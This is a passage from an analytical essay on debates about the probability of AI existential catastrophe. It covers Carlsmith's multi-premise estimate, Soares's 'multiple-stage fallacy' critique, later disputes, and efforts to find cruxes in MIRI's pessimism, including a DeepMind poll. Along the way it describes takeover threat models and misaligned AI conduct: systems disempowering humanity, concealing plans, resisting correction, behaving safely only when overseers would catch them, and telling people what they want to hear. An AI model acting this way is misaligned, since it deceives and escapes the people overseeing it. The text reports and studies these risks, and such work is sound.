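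This argument needs some independent reason to think catastrophe is likely, as Bensinger partly acknowledged. He noted that careful study can justify great confidence that a sufficiently specific event won't happen, such as drawing a magenta ball from an urn that holds balls of seventeen colours. He also asked what evidence would raise Carlsmith's probability, which the premises make it possible to answer. The last column of the table shows the chance of catastrophe rising to 25% if alignment proves much harder than its alternative, and to 38% if misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's numbers therefore imply that survival is more likely than not even after a disaster of that size, and a reader who finds this absurd can dispute that particular estimate.

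### Why splitting might lower the answer

In a long response, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praises the report as clear and well reasoned, disputes several of its judgments about AI, and then criticises its style of argument.

Soares argues that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will tend to put each step at around 50%, which drives the product of n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, for six steps, and 1 in 8, or 12.5%, for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean. Soares therefore worries that Carlsmith's probabilities are mostly a result of the method.

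The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. If Carlsmith had been saying "about half" out of habit, his three-premise version should have come out near 12.5%, but it came out just under 5% because he put two of the three premises well below half. However, he already had the six-premise answer when he wrote the short version, had tried to keep his numbers consistent, and admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the six. The appendix is therefore poor evidence for either Carlsmith or Soares.

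Soares's second point is about conditional probabilities. His example is the American election analyst Nate Silver, who estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying probabilities for a series of stages. A candidate who survives the first few stages is likelier to survive the rest, because surviving them is evidence of his strength. Soares thinks the same is true of the future in general. If the first two steps of an unlikely-sounding story have already happened, some underlying force is probably driving the whole story, and the later steps deserve much higher probabilities than they seemed to at the outset.

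A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that a candidate faces six hurdles and has the same chance of clearing each, but a forecaster has no idea what that chance is and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The probability that he clears the first hurdle is 1/2. Clearing it is evidence that he is good, so the probability for the second is 2/3, for the third 3/4, and so on up to 6/7. The chance that he clears all six is

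1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, or about 14%.

A forecaster who said 50% every time would get 1.6%, about nine times too low. Each factor in the correct calculation is still an ordinary conditional probability, and the forecaster's only mistake would be using the first factor's correct value for all of them.

Soares goes further and demands that by the later stages the probabilities be so extreme that dividing the remaining steps again couldn't lower the total. This follows because dividing a step doesn't change what has to happen. If a runner has a 90% chance of finishing a race, his chance of reaching halfway multiplied by his chance of finishing from there must still be 90%, and dividing the course further doesn't change the total.

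His third point is that a list of stages leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as a developer accidentally releasing a dangerous system that didn't even look attractive to deploy. He thinks people should use more disjunction in their models, and that this is one reason his own probability of catastrophe is higher than the product of his estimates for the stages.

### Soares's two answers

Soares also estimated Carlsmith's premises himself. On the three-premise version, his numbers and Carlsmith's compare as follows.

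| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity, and this is a catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | about 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. The first row of the table accounts for a factor of 1.3, the second for 2.7, and the last for nearly 5. So the two men differ most over what happens once misaligned systems are out in the world, and much less over when AI will arrive.

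Soares explains why in his comments. He doubts that AI will cause a trillion dollars of damage without going on to kill everyone, because he thinks the range of ability in which a system could do one but not the other is narrow. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He says the coronavirus did far more than a trillion dollars of damage, and he would bet heavily that governments still won't stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had provoked a strong reaction. But he found the argument about the narrow range fairly persuasive and said he had been thinking of revising his disempowerment premise to reflect it. Raising that premise from 40% to 80% would have doubled his total to about 10%.

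Soares then tried the six-premise version, quickly choosing probabilities to the nearest 5%. He gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He had guessed beforehand that the longer list would give him a lower total than the shorter one, and he takes the result as a sign that he too had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

The two lists describe the same catastrophe, so he should have got the same answer from both. In the short version he gave 95% to everything that follows the deployment of misaligned systems. In the long version he split this into damage and disempowerment and gave each 95%, which multiplies to about 90%. To match his first answer he needed about 97.5% for each, but he was rounding to the nearest 5%, which may explain part of the drop. The drop is also a small example of the habit he describes, because people tend to think in round numbers and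 to feel that 95% is already bold.

Soares's two answers don't match, so at least one is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which. He thinks even the higher one is too low. Someone else could say that the longer list made him notice doubts that the shorter one had hidden, which is the danger Carlsmith warned of when he defended using many premises. Either way, the effect is modest. Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 70 points apart on the same three premises.

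### A conjunctive case for survival

As another check, Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument as a case for humanity being fine, which gives survival a probability of about 95%. Soares points out that this doesn't meet his objection at all, because the restated argument is disjunctive, meaning that humanity survives if any one of several conditions holds, such as APS systems proving infeasible, the incentives being weak, or alignment being easy. A person who says "about half" to each of six ways of surviving will conclude that survival is 63/64 likely, by the same arithmetic that made catastrophe 1/64 likely.

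He proposes writing the case for survival as a conjunction instead. To reach 2070 alive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance that all three hold is

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225, or 22.5%.

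Soares says that these aren't his own numbers and that he only wants to show what an argument of this form feels like. Modest-sounding doubts about each premise, which made catastrophe unlikely in Carlsmith's argument, make survival unlikely in this one. He concludes that a careful person has to reconcile a conjunctive account of catastrophe with a conjunctive account of survival, and that Carlsmith has supplied only the first.

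There is no contradiction between Carlsmith's 5% and this 22.5%. Carlsmith's six premises together amount to a catastrophe, so their product is a minimum for its probability. Soares's three conditions set a maximum for the probability of survival, as long as humanity really does need all three. If both lists were right, the chance of ruin would be at least 77.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% would be true but uninformative. The exercise therefore depends on the word "need", and Carlsmith attacks it there. He says that people would surely have some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a research community of middling competence might still solve an easy problem. Suppose that all three conditions would guarantee survival, and that without all three the chance is 20%. The total would then be

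0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 0.38, or 38%.

Soares makes the same complaint against Carlsmith, that a list of stages leaves out ways of reaching the outcome that skip some of them. The complaint applies to any conjunctive argument, whichever outcome the argument favours. Carlsmith still found the exercise helpful and asked Soares for more formulations of the basic case.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith's general answer is that arguments have a true degree of conjunctiveness, and that whoever writes one out should try to capture it. The prediction that a particular person will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark eats him is conjunctive, so anyone assessing it should split it up and multiply the probabilities of its parts. Other predictions, such as a detailed forecast of how some technology will develop over the next five years, are conjunctive in a less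 obvious way. A rule against using many stages would give the wrong answer for all of these. He thinks the right number of stages depends on the case and takes judgment. Soares agreed that some arguments are naturally conjunctive and others disjunctive, and said his complaint was about which kind the case for survival is.

Carlsmith also accepts that a hidden common cause can connect the stages, and he proposes making that cause a premise. If Trump's skill as a campaigner would carry him through every stage, a forecaster should estimate how likely he is to have that skill, and allow separately for the chance that he wins without it. For AI, Carlsmith suggests three candidates: a fast and concentrated jump in AI abilities, a general incompetence of civilisation, and the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". He also sketches an argument with two premises, that AGI arrives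 by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about what happens next.

The previous section treated premises with a common source in the same way, and the result there depended on the probability of the underlying picture. This treatment also limits how much correlation Soares can claim. As Carlsmith points out, the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. They are connected mostly through evidence about whose judgment is reliable. If Yudkowsky proves right about the difficulty, that is some reason to trust him about governments too.

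Carlsmith gives less weight to the objection that he left out other routes to disaster. Almost any scenario in which AI permanently disempowers humanity will satisfy his premises about capable systems, a trillion dollars of damage, and the loss of power itself. The most likely routes that his premises miss are those in which somebody builds a dangerous system without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity, or in which alignment is easy and people fail anyway. He doubts that these make up as much as half of the total risk. If he is right, counting them would less than double his 5%, and most of the gap between 5% and 77% would remain.

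Carlsmith thinks the real explanation of the gap is simpler. He is more hopeful than Soares on many separate questions, such as how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves, and how competent people are. He gives a substantial probability to "no" on many premises where Soares is above 90%, "and this adds up". Similarly, in the forum discussion, he had told a commenter who shared Bensinger's suspicion of Carlsmith's method that he doubted critics of his overall estimate would accept his numbers for the premises and reject only the multiplication.

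Carlsmith's reply is convincing about the comparison between the two men, because multiplying Soares's own numbers, a method Soares distrusts, still gives 69% or more. It is less convincing as a defence of Carlsmith's individual numbers. Soares claims that the method influences people as they choose a number for each premise. Someone influenced this way would sincerely report that they just happened to be doubtful about many things.

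### The reviewers' numbers

The probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for his six premises provide a little data on the matter. One analyst calculated the correlation between reviewers' probabilities for each of the 15 pairs of premises. Thirteen were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, there would be a 0.4% chance of two or fewer being negative.

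The analyst rightly warned readers to give that 0.4% almost no weight. The 15 correlations all come from the same few people's answers to the same six questions, so they aren't independent. The analyst also left out one anonymous reviewer. Soares gave figures for three stages rather than six premises, so the analyst had to make up separate ones by splitting his 95% for the second stage equally between two premises and his 95% for the third equally among three. This gave Soares 97% or 98% on five of the six premises. One person who is far above the others on every question will pull nearly all the correlations upwards, and might alone account for much of the pattern.

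Even perfect data of this kind would only show that some people are generally more pessimistic than others, perhaps because they apply the same rules of thumb to several premises. For instance, someone who thinks incentives usually override caution will probably expect companies both to build APS systems and to deploy them recklessly. This is a reason to suspect that one person's errors on different premises are correlated. It can't show that Carlsmith's conditional probabilities were too low, because his numbers might already account for the connection.

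The analyst has a better argument that doesn't depend on the correlations. People usually estimate the chance of AI catastrophe because somebody else has said that it is high. If the first three stages come true against a sceptic's expectations, the sceptic has learned that the other person's picture of the world predicts better than their own. They should then trust it more on the fourth stage, even if they still don't understand how that stage would happen. Similarly, a trader who has lost money betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate before betting against Boeing on Thursday, even if their analysis of Boeing hasn't changed. It is very hard to imagine this change of mind in advance, because it means deferring to reasoning one doesn't share. This makes Carlsmith's remark about Yudkowsky being right in general look more important than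 its casual wording suggests.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, made a complaint related to Soares's. He thinks Carlsmith's framing draws attention to how a particular AI system might cause a disaster, when the harder problem is to reach a state in which no developer anywhere will deploy such a system. He compares aiming for that state to planning a board game around the positions from which a player would expect to win. People who think about avoiding a single disaster may underrate how many actors have to avoid one, so very high probabilities for some of the premises might be correct even though they would feel overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that the number of actors mattered, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, such as people misusing AI.

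Lifland used the six premises anyway. He assigned them 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, for a product of about 30%, and put the chance of any AI-related existential catastrophe at 35% to 40%. He therefore thought Carlsmith's premises covered at least three-quarters of the risk, which gives some support to Carlsmith's claim that few routes bypass them. Three people have now used the same six stages and reached 5%, 30% and 69%. The format may have lowered all three estimates, but it doesn't force a low answer.

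### Is it a fallacy?

Some of Soares's readers have concluded that multiplying the probabilities of stages is itself a mistake. One half-joking reply calls this belief a fallacy too. The chain rule, a theorem of probability, says that the probability of every stage happening equals the probability of the first multiplied by that of each later stage given the ones before it. The mistakes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe come from using the wrong probabilities or treating a stage as necessary when it isn't. As an example of the first mistake, suppose that every jelly bean in a jar is the same colour, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is one in three. Somebody who multiplied 1/3 by itself 100 times would get practically zero, because they had ignored that if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too.

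In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter defended breaking a question into steps. He said from experience that good forecasters often do this, though the longest chain he could remember using had four steps. He argued that people tend to be too impressed by alarming first signs, such as a border clash that might lead to war, and that working through the later steps helps them see how much else has to happen. He added that listing several routes that each seem fairly plausible can push estimates too high.

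Another commenter worried that Carlsmith's method removed a useful discipline. He said the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes progress by examining one simple argument from every side until he finds where it breaks, whereas assigning a probability to each of six steps blends pieces of many worldviews into one total. Carlsmith replied that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* can easily be read as an argument with several steps but no probabilities, so readers can't tell how likely Bostrom thinks the conclusion is. Carlsmith had the humbler aim of letting people say which part of an existing argument they disagreed with and by how much.

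Nuño Sempere, who belongs to the same forecasting group as Lifland, objects to how people use the label "multiple-stage fallacy". When a sensible breakdown of the argument gives a low number, he says, the method may be biased, or the event may really require several things to happen. He thinks a reasonable person should give some probability to each explanation. Instead he felt social pressure to accept that a blog post by Soares had refuted Carlsmith's approach. He leaned towards the second explanation and put the chance of doom at about 10%.

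Sempere's complaint is about a community's habits, and he offers it as a personal impression, but it identifies a real gap in Soares's argument. Soares gives good reasons to expect a multiplied estimate to be too low, but no way to tell by how much, so a reader can't get from 5% to any particular higher number. Sempere's other doubts don't help Carlsmith much, because Sempere distrusts any long chain of reasoning made from vague concepts, and Carlsmith's premises contain several such concepts.

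Pessimists can also commit the fallacy. They often argue that many things will change when AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, and that people can't get all of them right on the first try. Suppose that 24 things change and that developers have a 95% chance of handling each. If the 24 are independent, the chance of handling all of them is only 29%. For a 90% chance of handling all 24, developers would need about 99.6% on each. Anyone who makes this argument needs a reason to think that the 24 problems are independent, because the understanding that let a developer handle the first dozen might well let them handle the rest.

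### The later quarrels

The dispute over Carlsmith's numbers resumed in 2025, during an online argument about whether moderate or extreme positions had proved more accurate. Yudkowsky cited the 5% estimate as an example of the multiple-stage fallacy and mocked it for including only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Another researcher replied that Carlsmith had not written that. The premise concerns strong incentives to build APS systems, a much narrower category than agents, when building them is feasible. Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The researcher still agreed with him that the report suffered from the fallacy and was wrong in an important way.

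A third participant then offered to bet on the premise. He thought spending of more than $1 billion a year would be a fair definition of strong incentives, and he could hardly imagine a definition that companies didn't already meet. The researcher had something much larger in mind, and he gave the premise only a 90% or 95% probability because some other kind of system might be more competitive by the time APS systems became possible. He also found little in the report about what "strong" meant.

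The disputed premise barely affects the result. If Carlsmith had given the incentives premise 100% instead of 80%, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 6.4%. The 80% may still reveal something about his judgment, which was Yudkowsky's point. But the episode mostly illustrates a weakness Carlsmith had admitted, that his premises weren't precise enough to bet on. People who agree about the facts can still disagree about whether such a premise has come true.

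A clearer test of the objection came after Soares and Yudkowsky published their book. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger on philosophy, reviewed it and put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, a level of risk he called insane to accept. He reached it through five stages. He thought there was a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. If somebody does, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, there is a 70% chance that better methods will. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that people notice a near miss and shut the systems down. If they don't, there is a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five protections fail is

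0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026.

Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that he had avoided it by making each probability conditional on the failure of the earlier protections. He also thought his stages were less strongly correlated than those in Silver's forecast, where a candidate who passed the first few would very likely pass them all.

In a detailed reply, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, grants that reasoning in stages is sometimes good but says that declaring one's numbers conditional isn't enough to avoid the fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had written that an outside view of each step, meaning a judgment from general experience without a detailed model of the case, leaves considerable uncertainty about many of them. Harms considers this the same fallacy, because a person deep in a chain of specific suppositions can't fall back on a general feeling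 of uncertainty. In his example, which leads to a pessimistic answer, humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. If 99% feels like a reasonable guess for each year, the chance of surviving all hundred is only 37%.

Harms is right that the word "conditional" doesn't prove much, as two stages in the review show. Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70% chance of working, and gives better methods a 70% chance of working if ordinary training fails. But that failure would be evidence that alignment is hard. The second 70% would be defensible if he had lowered it from, say, 85% to account for this, but he doesn't appear to have done so. If it should be 40%, and the chance of a successful shutdown after both approaches fail should be 30% instead of 60%, his total probability of doom rises from 2.6% to about 9%.

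Harms also thinks the five stages leave out other routes to disaster. Malicious people could use an obedient superintelligence to build a weapon, a single rogue system might do enormous harm even if most AIs were aligned, or people might gradually lose power as they came to depend on machines. Bentham's Bulldog himself gives the misuse of AI a probability of 8%, about three times the 2.6% he gets by multiplying his five stages. He was estimating only the risk from misalignment, so he made no error in leaving misuse out, but 2.6% is much lower than the total risk of ruin from AI that his figures imply.

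None of these corrections brings him near MIRI's position. With the two lower conditional probabilities, he would reach 27% only if he also cut the chance that ordinary training works from 70% to 10%. Harms therefore argues against the stages one at a time. On ordinary training, he says that training on people's approval teaches an AI to tell them what they want to hear, and that present AIs look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm.

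## Whether a view held as a whole can have cruxes

Harms answered Bentham's Bulldog by disputing his stages one at a time. That takes a lot of work, and anyone who wants to treat MIRI's case the same way would want to know first which claims would change a MIRI writer's mind if shown to be false. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a method for finding such claims.

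### What counts as a crux

*Double Crux* (Sabien 2017) describes a method for two people who disagree about some claim A. They look for a double crux, which is a second statement, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. The person who believes A would give it up if they lost their belief in B alone, and the person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B was true. In Sabien's example, the two people disagree about school uniforms, and B is the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. He counts finding B as progress even before anyone knows whether it is true, because the two people now agree that their views on A depend on it. Ideally, B is also easier to check than A.

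CFAR's instructions also cover people who differ only in confidence, such as one who is 60% sure of a claim and another who is 90% sure. Many of MIRI's critics are in this position, since they think ruin is a real possibility and object only to the near-certainty. The crux they want from a MIRI writer is a claim that, if shown to be false, would lower that writer's confidence in ruin from 95% to, say, 50%.

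An example shows how cruxes differ from things that resemble them. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 11% chance that a bridge is unsafe (odds of 1 to 8). Three inspectors then independently report that it is unsafe, and each report is four times as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe. Each report multiplies the odds by four, which brings them to 8 to 1, or 89%. If one report turns out to be forged, her estimate drops to 67% and she still thinks the bridge is unsafe. If two are forged, it drops to 33% and she changes her mind.

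Each report is strong evidence, but none is a crux for her. Any two of them are a joint crux, a set of claims whose failure together would change her mind, though no single failure would. A report can also be a premise without being a crux. If she writes to the mayor that the bridge is unsafe because all three inspectors say so, one forged report would ruin her argument without changing her opinion of the bridge. She and a colleague could also have a real disagreement about whether the second inspector was sober, but losing that dispute wouldn't change either one's mind about the bridge.

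Sabien allows for beliefs like the engineer's. He says two people may find that each has "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and that they should say so and carry on. A critic could disprove three of the eight without changing the believer's verdict, and might well suspect stubbornness. The believer can prevent this by saying in advance that any five are enough.

### Beliefs with many supports

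Some people in this community hold that every belief should have a single crux. *Death by a Single Cut*, a LessWrong post, claims that anyone who can't reduce an argument to its cruxes doesn't know why they believe its conclusion. Its writer believes there is no monkey in the closet because they looked, and because monkeys don't live in the Pacific Northwest. Only the first reason could change the writer's mind if it were reversed. A commenter replied with a counterexample. They believe their friend Albert has just converted to Christianity because both Albert and another friend, Beth, told them so, and they would still believe it if either report proved mistaken. "Both of them told me" can't be the crux, because one mistaken report would make that statement false without changing the belief.

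The commenter is right, and so was Gregory Lewis, who argued in *Contra double crux* (2017) that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. One of his examples of a belief that rests on many considerations was about whether MIRI does good work. He added that a claim that would settle the matter for one person can barely affect the other. He preferred what he had seen good philosophers do, which is to trade their strongest considerations and first discuss the ones most likely to change somebody's confidence.

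If Lewis is right, the absence of a single crux is no evidence that MIRI's writers are being evasive. But a belief with many supports can still have cruxes. Another commenter on *Death by a Single Cut* imagined a plan that any of 300 problems could foil, each with an independent 5% chance of happening. Someone who rejects the plan can't name any one problem as the reason, but their rejection does depend on the problems being independent. If the problems all happened together or not at all, the plan would very probably succeed.

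*A taxonomy of Cruxes* says that joint cruxes with two parts are common and those with three are less so. It similarly warns that someone who claims to need ten separate refutations before changing their mind has probably missed an assumption that several of their arguments share. The engineer would be in this position if all three inspectors had used the same gauge. No single report would be a crux for her, but "the gauge works" would be, and she might never have thought to mention it. *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* reports from experience that shared cruxes turn up even among people who expect their beliefs to rest on many small considerations.

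*A taxonomy of Cruxes* also separates causal cruxes from evidential ones. A causal crux is one of the reasons a person holds a belief. An evidential crux is something they could learn that would change their mind, whether or not it was ever a reason for the belief. In one training session, a participant who thought advertising destroyed value said he would change his mind if he learned that beer commercials didn't destroy value. Beer commercials were the case he was surest of, but they weren't the reason he held the view.

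Yudkowsky and Soares both say they can't fully put the sources of their view into words. This excuses them from naming a causal crux but not an evidential one, because a person can know what would astonish them without knowing where their expectations came from.

### Looking for cruxes in conversation

In 2021, MIRI set up a series of private discussions on the chat service Discord. Soares moderated while Ngo and Yudkowsky talked, and others joined later. Much of the argument was about whether an AI could do useful science without becoming a dangerous goal-seeker, which Ngo thought more likely than Yudkowsky did. Ngo also kept asking for predictions made in advance.

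Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who joined the discussion later, proposed a main crux. As he understood Yudkowsky, the space of possible minds contains a "pit of generality", and an AI that gets close enough to its edge is bound to improve itself catastrophically. Yudkowsky thought this was very probably true of an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and was less sure about AIs further below that level. He distinguished this from the claim that AI might improve a great deal before reaching the edge, through more computing power and training. His model put no strong limit on how fast that earlier improvement would go.

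Tallinn had offered one crux, and Yudkowsky turned it into two claims that he held with different degrees of confidence. So he can divide his view when given a definite proposal. But he did not say that giving up either claim would make him less pessimistic, and elsewhere in the exchange he suggested that giving up most such claims wouldn't. He described several phases by which an AI might come to hide its plans and then act on them, and warned that this plot was "not robust in the way that the predicted ending is robust". If he is right, critics won't find his crux by attacking the steps of such a story.

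Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had a longer exchange with Soares. It began in late 2022 with Soares's notes on a draft essay, which were later published as *Truth and Advantage*. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarises what followed. Soares reviewed the summary and broadly endorsed its account of his views.

They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower people, pursues aims such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and does not reliably refrain from obviously dangerous acts like releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that companies that reward AIs for ambitious results will probably get systems that refrain from such acts only when their overseers would catch them. They disagreed about whether gentler training could produce a safe AI that does original alignment research.

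To find out why, Karnofsky proposed a hypothetical training process that he thought was fairly safe. Developers build a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and train it to predict text until it has the raw ability to do the work of today's best alignment researchers. Then they give it about ten rounds of further training to imitate one particular researcher. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation would be safe because the researcher is safe.

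Soares expected a dangerous AI anyway, for two reasons. Original research takes an AI beyond its training data, and he thinks it can do such research only if it has learned general habits such as removing obstacles, keeping its options open and working out what it is really trying to achieve. He also thinks an AI will learn these habits long before it learns to refrain robustly from dangerous acts. The data are full of examples of the habits, because people display them constantly, but real decency is much harder to pick out. The researcher doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would a patient schemer in the same position, so an AI could predict the researcher correctly without learning the difference between decency and scheming.

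Karnofsky believes Soares needs both claims to argue for this particular danger, so each is a crux. He said that if the process had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, he would think people might get lucky with the first such systems. At 10% or less, he would think they needed a big advance in some other direction. Soares was about 85% confident of the difficulty. If that is also his probability that the process fails, the remaining 15% lies between Karnofsky's two thresholds.

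A crux for this danger need not be a crux for ruin. Soares had put the chance of ruin above 90% a few months earlier. Even if ruin is certain if he is right about the difficulty, he must still think it more than one-third likely if he is wrong to get from 85% to more than 90%, since 0.85 + 0.15 × ⅓ = 0.90. The two figures measure different things, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that he has other reasons for pessimism. Talking him out of this one might lower his estimate a lot without making him an optimist.

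A commenter on Karnofsky's write-up gave Soares's argument much less weight than Soares does, but still thought the imagined training process "pretty doomed" because it could fail in several ways. The commenter traced the difference to a disagreement about what slows research down. In the commenter's account, Soares thinks researchers are held up mainly by the need to notice where their ideas are wrong and let go of them, while the commenter thinks the slow part is finding the right ideas among an enormous number of possible ones. Sabien expects this, since people who find one crux often have to look for another beneath it. Karnofsky moved a little towards Soares's view but did not come to share his confidence.

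### Scoring the list

Other people looked for cruxes by responding to the lethality list point by point. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* two weeks after the list appeared. He agreed that misaligned AI might well disempower humanity and that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. His first disagreement was that he thought people could learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated the need to succeed on the first critical try with the idea that people can learn little beforehand.

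Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team scored the list two months later and had the same complaint about many of its items. All eight had read the list at some point, but some rated the items from the original text and others from one- or two-sentence summaries. The results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* fall into four groups.

| Response | Items | Examples |
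|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 9 | A superintelligence could easily take over (2); training for a goal doesn't make an AI pursue that goal (16); accepting correction is unnatural for a goal-seeker (23) |
| Most disagreement | 4 | Somebody must use AI for one decisive act that stops others from building a deadly AGI (6); surviving worlds would have a plan by now (42) |
| Most controversial | 16 | The world can't just decide not to build AGI (4); intelligence has a simple core and alignment doesn't (22); the field isn't working on the lethal problems (38) |
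| None of these | 14 | People must succeed on the first critical try (3); training against a detector of bad thoughts also trains concealment (27) |

The team accepted several of the most theoretical items, including the one on resistance to correction, without concluding that ruin is nearly certain. For example, one respondent agreed that accepting correction is unnatural for a pure goal-seeker, but denied that every AI tends to become one. Two respondents mostly agreed with item 3, which Yudkowsky says contains practically all the real lethality, but called it misleading and cited Christiano's first disagreement. Another pointed out that item 3 is true by definition if "dangerous" just means that failure kills everyone.

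The post concedes that this was a flaw in the design. People often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk, so many answers fell in the middle of the scale. Separate ratings for agreement and importance would have been better. When a person accepts a statement but rejects what someone else infers from it, the crux is the inference, which is not one of the numbered statements on the list.

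Some comments do show how items depend on one another. One respondent agreed that building only weak systems won't be enough (item 5), assuming that the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI (item 4). Another agreed that the builders of a safe AI will have to run a system capable of killing everyone (item 9), but only if item 5 holds. So for these people, the need to run such a system depends on the failure of cooperation, and item 4 divided the team. The list itself doesn't mark this dependence.

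From the controversial items the team drew seven cruxes, all in the form of questions:

- How powerful does a system or plan have to be to save the world?
- Is global cooperation so hard that AGI would have to supply new technology to make it work?
- Will people know how capable their models are?
- Will capabilities increase smoothly?
- Will AIs become useful for alignment or cooperation before they become good at deception?
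- How strongly do AIs tend towards pursuing goals at any cost?
- How much more does an aligned AGI cost than an unaligned one?

In a later review, the post's author said her views on these had shifted somewhat. A year of progress on AI governance had made her somewhat more optimistic about cooperation, and the language models of the time seemed surprisingly free of relentless goal-seeking for their level of ability. She had hoped that other groups would run the poll with separate ratings, but none seemed to have done so. Her answers are now old, and the models have changed a great deal since, but she could say which developments had changed her views and in which direction.

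Several critics share nearly the same crux, which is whether there will be a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. Christiano's first disagreement depends on it, and so does the DeepMind team's question about smooth progress. Karnofsky listed the chance of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that leaves its supervisors far behind, as his other big disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, which assessed the list in April of that year, treats the timing of the shift as the main thing that divides Yudkowsky from his critics. On the view that there is no sharp break, developers only need methods that carry over from each system to the next, not across several generations.

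MIRI's writers don't seem to have the same crux. A commenter who defended the list against the 2026 assessment compared gradual improvement to foiling a very clever thief. The owner can build a wall and hide decoy gold, and each trick works for a while, but the owner keeps making the thief cleverer and the thief still wants the money. The commenter thinks smooth progress postpones the disaster without preventing it. This is the lopsidedness that Lewis described. Proof that AI will improve smoothly might satisfy many critics that the risk is moderate but leave a pessimist fairly pessimistic, while proof of a sharp break would move the critics much further.

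### The crux that Soares names

Soares did name a crux in the July 2022 post where he called ruin disjunctive. He wrote that one possibility he already knew of could by itself defeat his whole argument, namely that humanity might be "going to rapidly become much more competent about AGI" than it seems to be about everything else.

This fits Sabien's definition, at least the version for degrees of confidence. Suppose again that survival requires five independent things, each 90% likely if humanity becomes far more competent. Someone sure of such a change would put survival at 0.9⁵, or 59%, and ruin at 41%, which is still an appalling risk but not near-certain doom.

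The crux Soares names, humanity's competence, is a double crux only with some opponents. Someone whose hope rests on governments recognizing the danger in time disagrees with him on this point, and would lose most of that hope if Soares convinced them. Bentham's Bulldog, who gives ordinary training a 70% chance of making AI safe enough, wouldn't lose much hope, because he thinks people would probably survive even if they were as incompetent as usual. How much competence people need also depends on how hard alignment is, which the crux leaves out. If alignment proved easy, Soares would have to change his mind even if humanity became no more competent. He does allow some chance that his model is badly wrong in another way, but he doesn't say what would persuade him of it.

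Checking the crux is harder, partly because Soares doesn't say how much more competent humanity would have to become, or how soon. The obvious evidence is how people respond to warnings, but the two sides interpret it differently. Yudkowsky, like Soares, counts the American response to COVID as a bad sign, and in the 2021 discussions he said that officials might treat an AI disaster as a chance to expand their budgets. A more hopeful person could reply that regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the outbreak. The DeepMind poll's author took wider acceptance of the risks as a reason for optimism about cooperation, but Soares could agree that people are more worried and still deny that they are more competent.

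Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book proposes an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence, which they would presumably count as a competent response. If governments signed and enforced such a treaty, Soares's crux would be settled against him. But the treaty would also remove much of the danger, so the test would come too late for anyone who wanted to know beforehand whether the danger was as great as he says. To make the crux useful earlier, he would have to name some smaller step and say how much it would change his view.

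### Whether refuting one claim leaves the conclusion standing

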